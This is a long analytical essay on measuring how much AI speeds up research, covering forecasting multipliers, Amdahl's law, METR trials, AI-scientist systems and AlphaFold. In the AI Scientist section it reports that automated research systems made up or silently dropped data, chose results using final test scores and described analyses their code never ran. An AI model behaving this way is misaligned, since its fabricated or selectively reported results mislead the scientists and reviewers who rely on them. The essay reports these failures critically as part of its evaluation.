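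Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that these values are guesses. For the superhuman coder, they assumed that coding would become about 100 times as fast and then estimated how a company would use that speed. The company could give its best team all the chips for a while, since the team would no longer leave them idle while writing code (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times). It could also run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times), catch more bugs and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times), and design more elaborate tests (1.1 to 1.5 times). They made a small deduction because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots. The product was 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

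The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. The forecasters thought this was too high and preferred two estimates based on surveys, which gave 26 and 24. The agreement between these two is weaker evidence than it looks, because both include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. That factor came from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The second estimate also relies on answers from five current or former employees of AI companies, which ranged from about 1.5 to 20.

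### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the total gain from speeding up only part of a process. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

total speedup = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose AI does 80% of the work 50 times as fast. The other 20% still takes 20% of the original time, and the automated part now takes 1.6%. The project takes 21.6% as long as before, so it goes about 4.6 times as fast. Making the AI ten times faster again would only raise this to just under 5. Extending it to 90% of the work, at the original speed, would raise it to 8.5. (The ceiling calculated earlier for the kidney project is the case where the automated part takes no time at all.)

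By this formula, coding 100 times as fast would speed up research fivefold only if coding took about 81% of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland get to 5 without assuming this, by supposing that the company would reorganise its research around faster coding. The formula doesn't account for such a change because it assumes that people go on doing the same work.

They reply similarly to people who use Amdahl's law to argue that multipliers must stay small. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time, and an AI is brilliant at choosing experiments but useless at running them. The law seems to limit the gain to a factor of two. But if each experiment the AI chooses is three times as valuable, research goes three times as fast even though nobody runs experiments any faster.

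The reply is correct, but it applies only where better choices can reduce the amount of work needed. In the kidney project, a better choice of gene could save years of experiments on the wrong genes, but the team would still have to do the mouse study for the right one.

If AI does everything that people do, the speed of research will be limited only by steps that don't depend on how fast a worker is. One example in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the training run, which can take three months or more. If a company needs six months to produce a new model and the training run takes three of them, faster researchers can at most halve the time. The company might avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct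 evidence about how much these methods could help.

### Research on a fixed supply of chips

Amdahl's law also leaves out the possibility of using more of one input to make up for a shortage of another. For example, extra researchers might partly compensate for a lack of chips by thinking harder about each experiment. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, extra researchers are useless without extra chips. If σ is 1 or more, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips.

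A standard formula for research output, giving labour (*L*) and computing power (*C*) equal weight, is:

output = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is 0.7, ρ is about −0.43. When *L* and *C* are both 1, output is 1. If *L* then grows without limit while *C* stays at 1, *L*^ρ shrinks to zero because ρ is negative. Output approaches (½)^(1/ρ), which is 2^(0.7/0.3), or about 5, so even an infinite number of researchers would make research only about five times as productive.

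The ceiling depends enormously on σ:

| σ | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 times the output | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 1.38 times | 2.4 times | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 1.40 times | 2.9 times | 512 times |

Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett use 0.7 as an illustration because inputs in other parts of the economy often complement each other to about this degree. The figure itself is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. This is a reason to take the ceiling seriously, but it doesn't establish that the ceiling is 5.

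Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, for AI companies and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, labour and computing power were strong substitutes, so limited computing power would not put a ceiling on the speed-up. The second accounted for experiments growing along with the companies' best AI models and gave a σ close to 0, in which case adding researchers without adding chips would achieve almost nothing.

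The disagreement is about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Researchers may learn little about the largest models from small experiments, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might get better at it.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. This would be cheap, but it probably wouldn't do much to narrow down σ. As the second column of the table shows, doubling the labour raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 40% if σ is 0.9, and no manager could judge a difference that small. The difference only becomes large when labour increases far more than any company has been able to increase it. Companies that run large numbers of AI agents may therefore be the first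 to find out how far extra labour alone can raise output.

AI labour also uses chips that could be running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share may have started out tiny, but it could not keep growing at that rate for long.

The main objection to the ceiling is that better researchers find experiments that need less computing power. They can test an idea on a smaller model, notice a bug before the run starts, or choose a question that takes few chips to answer. In the formula, this has the same effect as increasing *C*, so it raises the ceiling. The same eight friends of the forecasters thought that a company whose staff all had the best researcher's taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose staff all had the median researcher's.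 If AI got 3.25 times as much out of each chip, the ceiling would rise from 5 to about 16.

There is some evidence that AI is getting better at making research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of decisions by Claude and by human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. A 64% win rate is far from making each chip three times as useful, but it counts against the idea that AI can only supply extra labor.

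In the fastest scenarios of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, most of the acceleration comes from better research taste. This makes arithmetic sense, because faster coding can speed up research only up to a ceiling, which better taste raises.

### Trials with programmers

The best-designed measurements are of the first quantity, time saved on a task. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 programmers, who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects in the study. The programmers listed 246 jobs that needed doing, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that job. When allowed to use AI, most used the code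 editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The jobs took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a reduction of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

Choosing the jobs before the coin flip avoided a problem with other studies, which had counted lines of code or completed changes. AI can increase both without anybody achieving more, by writing longer code or splitting a job into pieces. The trial still relied on the programmers' own reports of their hours, although most of them also recorded their screens. It was a hard test for AI because the programmers knew their projects extremely well and the projects had very high standards. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), 96 Google engineers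 did a complex task that the researchers chose, and those with AI took about 21% less time, with a wide margin of error.

Becker and colleagues' result is now mostly of historical interest as an estimate of what AI can do, because the tools have changed so much. The more lasting finding is that the programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. They thought the jobs took 0.8 times as long with AI, but they took 1.19 times as long.

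METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR (2026) warned that these figures were unreliable, mainly because more programmers refused to take part if it meant doing some of their work without AI, so the people and tasks that AI helped most were the most likely to be missing. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than in early 2025, but its data was only very weak evidence of how much.

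METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points out that programmers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes time per task misleading. Suppose a programmer used to finish a job in two hours, and now runs four agents on four such jobs and finishes them all in three. Each job takes 50% longer, but she completes about 2.7 times as many per hour. A trial that timed only individual jobs would show AI slowing her down.

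As AI appears to speed up research more, people have more reason to measure the effect, but random assignment gets harder. A company that believes AI makes its researchers much faster won't want to take the tools away from half of them for a month.

### Code, releases and discoveries

Counting output avoids the problem with parallel agents, but the result depends on which output is counted. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Measuring code would therefore give a multiplier of up to 2.8, measuring releases would give 1.3, and measuring public use might show hardly any gain.

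We would expect this if testing, reviewing and deciding what to build had become the bottleneck. Some of the extra code might also be for projects of little use. AI companies could do better, because a researcher's code can be useful without public downloads, but they can also write code that doesn't advance their research.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's total output, even if coding is only part of the job. In one common model, if coding accounts for half of a researcher's output and the other half stays the same, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

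The argument holds only if a line of code is as useful as it used to be and no more verbose. Becker and colleagues identified the same weakness in earlier studies. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him. I would treat his figure as an upper estimate until somebody checks what the extra code was for.

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in a study that had seemed to provide almost ideal evidence of how much AI speeds up science outside computing. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, had posted the paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, in November 2024. It claimed to follow 1,018 scientists at a large American company that gave randomly chosen teams an AI tool for designing materials. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. MIT said it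 had no confidence in either the data or the research, and asked for the paper to be taken down. Its numbers are not evidence, even of a small effect, and forecasts that relied on them need another source.

### Progress at whole companies

Surveys give higher numbers than the trials. Cunningham and colleagues cite a May 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a roughly fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor of 1.5 as the programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial, their real gain would be about 2.7 times, though nobody knows whether that correction still applies.

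Even if the estimate of a fourfold gain in labour is accurate, progress would speed up by much less. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, the gain would raise research output about 1.8 times. If research accounted for half of progress and chips supplied the other half at an unchanged pace, the models would improve about 1.4 times as fast.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out when the company must strengthen its safeguards, described a threshold at which one year brings as much overall progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024. It measured progress by effective computing power, which combines better algorithms with more chips. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year, so twice the pace would mean growth of roughly 1,000-fold in a year. A company could in principle reach the threshold by buying an extraordinary number of chips,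 without AI doing any research, so one also has to ask what caused the acceleration.

Anthropic found in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, but this doesn't show how much AI speeds up research, because Claude could lead a quarter of the projects without any of them finishing sooner. Ramez Naam's evidence from OpenAI and Google concerns the length of tasks that agents can complete. That doesn't measure speed either, because agents that reliably do hundreds of short tasks might still speed up a researcher's work a lot.

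More directly relevant is METR's finding the following month that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. If that means overall progress, and chips contributed as much as they used to, which was half of the earlier pace, then algorithms must have been improving about three times as fast. With σ at 0.7, this would take about 26 times as much research labour on the same chips. Anthropic's staff have never claimed a gain close to that. Either chips limit research much less than the manufacturing figure implies, or AI was improving the choice of experiments as well as the coding, or some of the acceleration had another cause.

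## Narrow scientific tools and general AI scientists

Most attempts to measure how much AI speeds up research have looked at language models that help people write software. In the rest of science, some developers build narrow scientific tools, each for one class of problem, such as predicting the shape of a protein. Others are building general AI scientists, systems that would carry out research from question to written result in more than one field.

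| | Narrow scientific tool | General AI scientist |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Examples or a simulator, a score to maximise, and a case to solve | A research goal in ordinary language, often with a dataset or some starting code |
| What the system does | Predicts an answer or searches for a good one | Reads papers, proposes hypotheses, writes and runs code, interprets the results and writes them up |
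| What people still do | Choose the problem, build the tool, test its answers and decide how to use them | Set the goal, do most laboratory work, pick out the promising results and check them |

### What makes a problem suitable for a narrow tool

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) said that a problem suits AI when it has an enormous number of possible answers, a clear measure of how good each answer is, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. The board game Go has all three. It has about 10^170 possible positions, the rules settle who has won, and a program can produce as many games as it needs by playing against itself. Hassabis and Manyika write that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, was the first proof that Hassabis could also use AI to solve problems in science.

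Part of the kidney project would also suit a narrow tool. Suppose the team has chosen a protein and wants a molecule that blocks it. Chemists could make far more molecules than anybody could test. For many proteins, laboratories have already measured how tightly thousands of molecules bind. A tool could learn from those measurements and score a billion new molecules, so the team would need to make only the best hundred. No such tool could decide whether the team should target scarring at all, because there are few comparable decisions to learn from and it may take a decade to find out whether one was right.

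The measure of success probably causes the most trouble, because a tool finds whatever scores well. A molecule might bind tightly to the kidney protein but also poison the liver. Someone has to anticipate this and add toxicity to the score, which requires more data. Scientists therefore do much of the thinking before a narrow tool starts work, when they turn a scientific question into a search problem.

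### The AI Scientist

In 2024, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced The AI Scientist, which does research in machine learning. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe four phases:

1. The user names a subfield, and a language model proposes ideas, each with a reason for pursuing it and an experimental plan. The system searches for similar papers and discards ideas that look too close to existing work.
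2. The system runs the experiments, either by editing code that a person supplied or by writing its own. When it writes its own, it tries many versions and builds on the best ones. It takes notes on the results as it goes.
3. It uses the notes and charts to fill in a blank conference paper section by section, searching the literature over 20 rounds to add citations.
4. An automated reviewer writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject it.

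The researchers tested the system on a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave it the workshop's theme, picked the most promising outputs at each stage and submitted three papers without editing them. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which. One of the three submissions scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI-generated paper.

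The workshop had a low bar for acceptance, taking 70% of submissions compared with 32% at the main conference, and Lu and colleagues thought none of their three papers was good enough for the main conference. They also point out that without their filtering, the system would still have written the same three papers, but alongside others and at greater cost. That's true, but picking out good work is part of research, and here people did it.

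The automated reviewer could not easily have replaced them. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%, the same as human reviewers achieved in an earlier consistency experiment. But it accepted 52% of the papers that had been rejected and rejected 17% of those that had been accepted, while the human error rates were the reverse. A system that used this reviewer to choose its own best work would let through about half of the papers that a conference would turn down. Lu and colleagues also rely on the reviewer for their finding that newer language models produce better papers.

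In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently tested the first version of the AI Scientist, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The research topic was how to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, such as those that suggest films. They had expected to need only a prompt, but they also had to supply a working program and two starting ideas. The AI Scientist added ten ideas and classed all twelve as new, although several were well known. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors.

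The other seven experiments each led to a paper, and four of those papers contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment was supposed to compare four settings but used the same setting every time. The papers cost about $6 each and took 3.5 hours of human work, mostly by an undergraduate. Beel and colleagues compare them to the work of a student rushing to finish an assignment.

The 42% failure rate is out of date because language models have become much better at writing code. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in July 2026 completed all the engineering, but the judges still rejected their results. Faulty methods may therefore remain a problem for longer than coding errors.

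In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) checked The AI Scientist's second version and another system, Agent Laboratory, for faulty methods. They gave both systems a newly invented task that no model could have seen before, working out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. Neither system seemed to look at the test answers, but both tended to make up data or drop some of the data they had been given, without mentioning it in their papers. Both also used results on the final test to decide which experiments to report, like a student who sits an exam five times and reports only the best mark. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* describes a similar problem in the second version's papers, which described using specialist physics software that their code never ran.

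Readers of a finished paper can easily miss these faults. Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect them, using equal numbers of faulty and sound examples. The model was right 53.7% of the time when given only the paper, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% when also given the code and logs. Acceptance by reviewers who see only the paper is therefore weak evidence that the research is sound. For Sakana's workshop papers, the team checked that the code matched the ideas, so people did this part of the work too.

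### Robin and Kosmos

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin to work on biology with human experimenters. It consists of two language-model agents that search the literature and one that analyses data. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

Given the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause it, with a laboratory test for each. A language model compared the proposals in pairs, and the top-ranked one was to help certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and ranked 30 candidate treatments. The researchers tested the top five on cells and gave Robin the data. One compound, Y-27632, helped the cells clear more debris. Robin suggested an experiment to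 see which genes the compound affected, and proposed more drugs to try. The researchers tested ten of these, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. It blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632.

Ripasudil increased the clearing 7.5-fold according to Robin's analysis but only 1.75-fold according to a human one. Both analyses found an improvement, but the difference in size would matter to a drug company. The papers Robin reviewed included one showing that Y-27632 had this effect on human eye cells, so Robin mostly connected a known effect to a disease. That is still valuable because such connections can go unnoticed for years. All of these experiments used cells in a dish, so they can't show that ripasudil would help patients.

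*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) seems too generous in describing the intellectual framework as "entirely AI-driven". People chose the disease, replaced the test material Robin proposed with beads that were easier to get, and turned its outlines into exact laboratory procedures. The data-analysis agent also relied heavily on prompts written by experts. A 2026 update adds a second candidate, the experimental drug KL001, and tests on cells taken more directly from human eyes. According to Nature Asia, Robin's developers and the team behind Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses, both say that a scientist would always be in the loop.

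Kosmos comes from Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse. It leaves out the laboratory and does far more analysis. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective, and Kosmos then works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it:

1. runs up to ten literature searches and data analyses in parallel
2. adds summaries of the results to a shared record of findings, which its developers call a world model
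3. uses the record to decide what to look into next

At the end it writes three or four reports, and every statement in them cites a paper or an analysis. The shared record keeps about 200 separate agent runs working towards the same objective. Together, these agent runs read an average of 1,500 papers and execute an average of 42,000 lines of code.

In one test, Kosmos analysed brain chemistry from 17 mice to find out why cooling protects the brain from injury. It reached the same main conclusion as the scientists who had collected the data, who had not yet published their work. It also tried to rule out a rival explanation but couldn't, because the measurements came from a single point in time. The scientists had already thought of the question, designed the experiment and shown that cooling protected the mice.

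In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked experts to check 102 statements from three of the system's reports without seeing the evidence it had cited. The experts judged 79.4% of the statements accurate.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Number of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Based on the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis, or interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

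The synthesis statements are the most important, because a discovery usually comes from working out what the data and the literature imply together. There are only 19 of them, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Even at the top of that range, a scientist would have to check each statement before spending months on an experiment.

Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that a full run was equivalent to about six months of their own research. Mitchener and colleagues calculated 4.1 months by allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis. On those assumptions, reading the 1,500 papers takes 375 hours, more than half the total. No human researcher would read that many papers in full for one project, so both figures are better measures of how much Kosmos does than of how much time it saves.

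### Robotic laboratories

Robin needed people to run its experiments, and Kosmos needs existing data. A robotic laboratory could run the experiments and collect the data. Adam had one in 2009, but its software worked only on yeast genes. A general language model could in principle use the same machines to run many kinds of experiment.

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. They aimed to make a protein more cheaply using the contents of broken-open bacteria, without living cells. GPT-5 designed plates of 78 ingredient mixtures, with each mixture tested four times. Software rejected any design the machines couldn't make. Robots then mixed the ingredients, left them to react for about 20 hours and measured the protein by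 its glow. GPT-5 wrote notes on the results and designed the next batch.

After six months, 480 plates and nearly 30,000 mixtures, the best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, which another group had published. A litre of the new mixture cost about 23% less and made 27% more protein.

GPT-5 doesn't deserve all the credit for this, as Buntz (2026) cautions in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*. Staff prepared and loaded the chemicals. Early on, repeats of the same mixture gave very different results, so staff reformulated some solutions to make the robots' measurements more reliable. Halfway through, they switched to a different DNA design, improved the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. Performance then jumped, but because they made these changes together,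 it is hard to tell which ones mattered.

The task also suited a narrow tool, because there were countless possible mixtures, the cost per gram was a clear measure, and the robots could produce plenty of data. Other groups had already used machine learning on similar problems. GPT-5's more distinctive contribution was to propose over 20 ingredients not on its list, several of which were in the best mixtures. A program that only adjusts the amounts of listed ingredients could not have proposed them.

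The example fills only part of the gap in the kidney project. Robots could run thousands of tests on kidney cells in small wells, but the mouse studies would still take months, and each would produce far less data.

### What each route implies for the milestone

Narrow tools could make science much faster without meeting any definition of the milestone. If one drug target in ten works and a team spends two years testing each in turn, it needs 20 years on average to find one that works. A tool that picked targets well enough for half of them to work would cut this to four years, making the search five times as fast. Automating all the computer work in the kidney project made it only 1.5 times as fast. Yet people would still do everything they did before on each target, so science would be no closer to meeting the definition of PASTA. A forecaster who watched only for automated scientists could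 miss most of the speedup.

Conversely, a general system could have all the abilities that PASTA requires but be too expensive for wide use. If it could do everything a good research team does, including the laboratory work, but cost twice as much, hardly any laboratory would use it until the price fell. Amodei's powerful AI is less likely to have so little use at first, because his definition requires millions of fast copies.

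Cheap systems could also add little, because someone has to check their output. At $15 a paper, a laboratory could generate 1,000 papers for $15,000. If an expert needed a day to check each paper and one in 50 was useful, finding each useful paper would take 50 days of an expert's time. Counting AI-written papers, or even accepted ones, would therefore be a poor way to track progress towards the milestone.

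The main argument for narrow tools is that their results are easier to trust. Developers can test a tool on thousands of cases with known answers and tell users where it tends to fail. People also still choose which questions to study. But each tool needs its own data and measure of success, and much of science has neither. Narrow tools may also draw scientists towards topics with plentiful data, so that science speeds up in fewer areas.

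General systems can work on questions that nobody has turned into a search problem, and they benefit from every improvement in their underlying language models. Unlike narrow tools, they could also remove the need for people to choose questions and connect one stage of research to the next, which is the point of Karnofsky's argument. However, this requires a skill close to synthesis, where Kosmos was least accurate. Better models will probably help, but feedback on synthesis is slow, as it is for research taste.

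A general system can also combine the two routes by calling narrow tools when it needs them. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* describes two early examples in chemistry, ChemCrow and Coscientist. ChemCrow gives a language model access to chemistry software, and Coscientist uses a language model to search the literature, plan experiments and run code. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) mentions another system that calls PySR, a program that searches for equations that fit a dataset.

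Combining a general model with narrow tools looks like the most promising approach, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. In the kidney project, a language model could identify the gene, use one tool to predict the shape of its protein and another to find molecules that might block it, and send the best ones to a robotic laboratory. Kosmos's results give this approach some support, since its statements were more reliable when they came from running an analysis than from interpretation.

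A combined system would still have to detect when a tool is unreliable, for example because the kidney protein is unlike any in the tool's training data. Errors also build up. If each of five steps is right 90% of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, the final answer is right only 59% of the time. But a combined system could qualify as PASTA, because Karnofsky's definition allows for a collection of systems. The narrow tools would then count towards the milestone if people no longer had to choose between them, check their answers or carry results from one to the next.

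## AlphaFold and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry

AlphaFold is the best-known narrow scientific tool. Two of the people who built AlphaFold 2 shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so it is a good case for working out what people mean when they ask for an AI that does "Nobel-level" science.

### Predicting the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard types. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs could bind to it. Biologists can read a protein's amino acid sequence cheaply from DNA, but finding its shape by experiment is much harder. The economists Hill and Stein write in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026) that it takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more for one protein. Since the 1970s, laboratories have worked out the shapes of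 about 130,000 different proteins, less than 0.1% of those with known sequences.

Researchers had spent about 50 years trying to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. A program can't try every possible shape, because a chain of 100 amino acids could in theory fold in about 10^47 ways.

In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe how the program predicts a protein's structure from its sequence and the sequences of related proteins, often from other organisms. It can also use the known structures of similar proteins, but it doesn't need them. The related sequences help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together over the course of evolution, so two positions that keep changing together are probably close in space.

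The prediction has three main steps:

1. The first part of the neural network builds up one table of information about the related sequences and another about every pair of positions in the chain, using each table to update the other. It also looks at positions three at a time, because the distances have to be consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C.
2. The second part turns this information into a shape. Every amino acid starts at the same point, and the network moves and rotates each one into place.
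3. The network takes its own result as a new input and refines it several times.

AlphaFold 2 predicts the position of every atom in a protein except the hydrogens, and gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Its developers trained it on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held about 175,000 experimental structures. They also used a trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 more sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on both these and the experimental structures.

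### The result at CASP14

Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction methods every two years in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). The organisers give entrants only the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but have not published, so entrants can't look up the answers. AlphaFold 2 entered the 14th round, CASP14, in 2020.

CASP's main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it as the average of the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. If a prediction places 75% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 95% within 2 and all of them within 4, it scores 92.5.

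AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP was 92.4, according to Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021) in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. CASP's assessors had long considered a score of 90 roughly equivalent to experimental accuracy. In the hardest category, for proteins with no detectable relative among the known structures, AlphaFold 2's median was 87. The first version of AlphaFold scored 58.9 in that category in 2018, and the best entrant in 2016 scored about 40.

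AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than any other entrant. Jumper and colleagues report a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method, leaving out the worst-placed 5% of each protein. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. CASP also ranks entrants by adding up how many standard deviations each of their predictions is above the average. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives AlphaFold 2 a total of 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1, in a field with 145 other entries. The runner-up was the laboratory of David Baker, who later shared the Nobel Prize with AlphaFold's developers.

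### What it still does poorly

Even at CASP14, AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on five of about 100 targets, three of which were parts of larger complexes. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues review the 2024 CASP round, in which most successful entrants used some version of AlphaFold. They think the best predictions for most single proteins are already as close to the experimental structures as experimental error allows.

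Predictions of complexes have improved enormously but are still less accurate than predictions of single proteins. Antibodies attached to their targets are especially difficult to predict, probably because the two molecules did not evolve together, so there are no matching mutations to learn from. For RNA, a molecule related to DNA, AI methods were no better than older ones, and nearly all predictions were poor unless a similar structure was already known. The most likely reason is that the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer RNA structures to train on.

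Many proteins also change shape when they bind to a drug or another protein, and AlphaFold usually predicts only one shape. Its high-confidence predictions can also be wrong. Hill and Stein cite Terwilliger and colleagues, who compared about 100 predictions with experiments and estimated that roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were in meaningfully wrong positions.

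Bouatta and colleagues add that AlphaFold 2 might miss the effect of a single mutation, because it relies on what a family of proteins has in common. This would be a problem in the kidney project, which began with people who have a weak version of one gene. AlphaFold might predict almost the same shape for the weak and normal proteins, which would not help explain why one of them causes less scarring.

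### Effects on later research

Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and the first 365,000 predictions in July 2021, and by a year later it had released over 200 million. Hill and Stein counted the experimental structures that researchers deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024 and found no decline. The number should have fallen if AlphaFold's predictions could replace experiments.

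Researchers used AlphaFold's predictions to help with their experiments. The most common way to determine a protein's structure is to fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the resulting pattern, which is much easier with a similar structure as a starting point. Before 2021, that starting structure had to come from an earlier experiment. By early 2024, researchers using this shortcut on a protein with no close relative among the known structures started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

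*AI in Science*, by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) of the Innovation Growth Lab, seems to show a much larger effect on output. They compared researchers whose work built on AlphaFold 2 with otherwise similar structural biologists. Those who built on it deposited 45% to 49% more experimental structures but published only 2.5% more papers. The lab's *Impacts of AI in science* discloses that Google DeepMind supported the study, although the lab kept control of the methods and the report. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't establish that AlphaFold caused the difference. One reason for doubt is that Yu, whom Hill and Stein cite, found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold in the first place.

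The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In a preprint, *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers citing AlphaFold 2. Even if AlphaFold had raised the output of the researchers who deposited those structures by 45%, the total number of structures would be only about 7% higher than without it. Hill and Stein could easily have missed a rise that small in their count. So even on the most generous reading of the evidence, AlphaFold has had a modest effect on how many structures the field produces.

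AlphaFold has probably had more influence on which proteins scientists study. Sun and colleagues found that the share of new structures from unfamiliar protein families had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, and stopped falling after AlphaFold 2's release. Papers that didn't cite AlphaFold showed no such change. This fits the idea that AlphaFold was responsible, but scientists who had already decided to study an unfamiliar protein would also have had more reason to use and cite AlphaFold.

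Hill and Stein have a better test because it doesn't depend on who chose to use AlphaFold. About 8% of the 546,646 proteins in their sample already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold revealed little about them, but it suddenly provided new information about the rest. Research on the two groups had been growing at similar rates before 2021. Afterwards, papers about proteins without an experimental structure increased by 16% to 25% relative to papers about those with one, and by 35% to 40% by 2024, not counting papers about structure itself. Some of this relative increase may reflect attention shifting between the groups rather than extra research.

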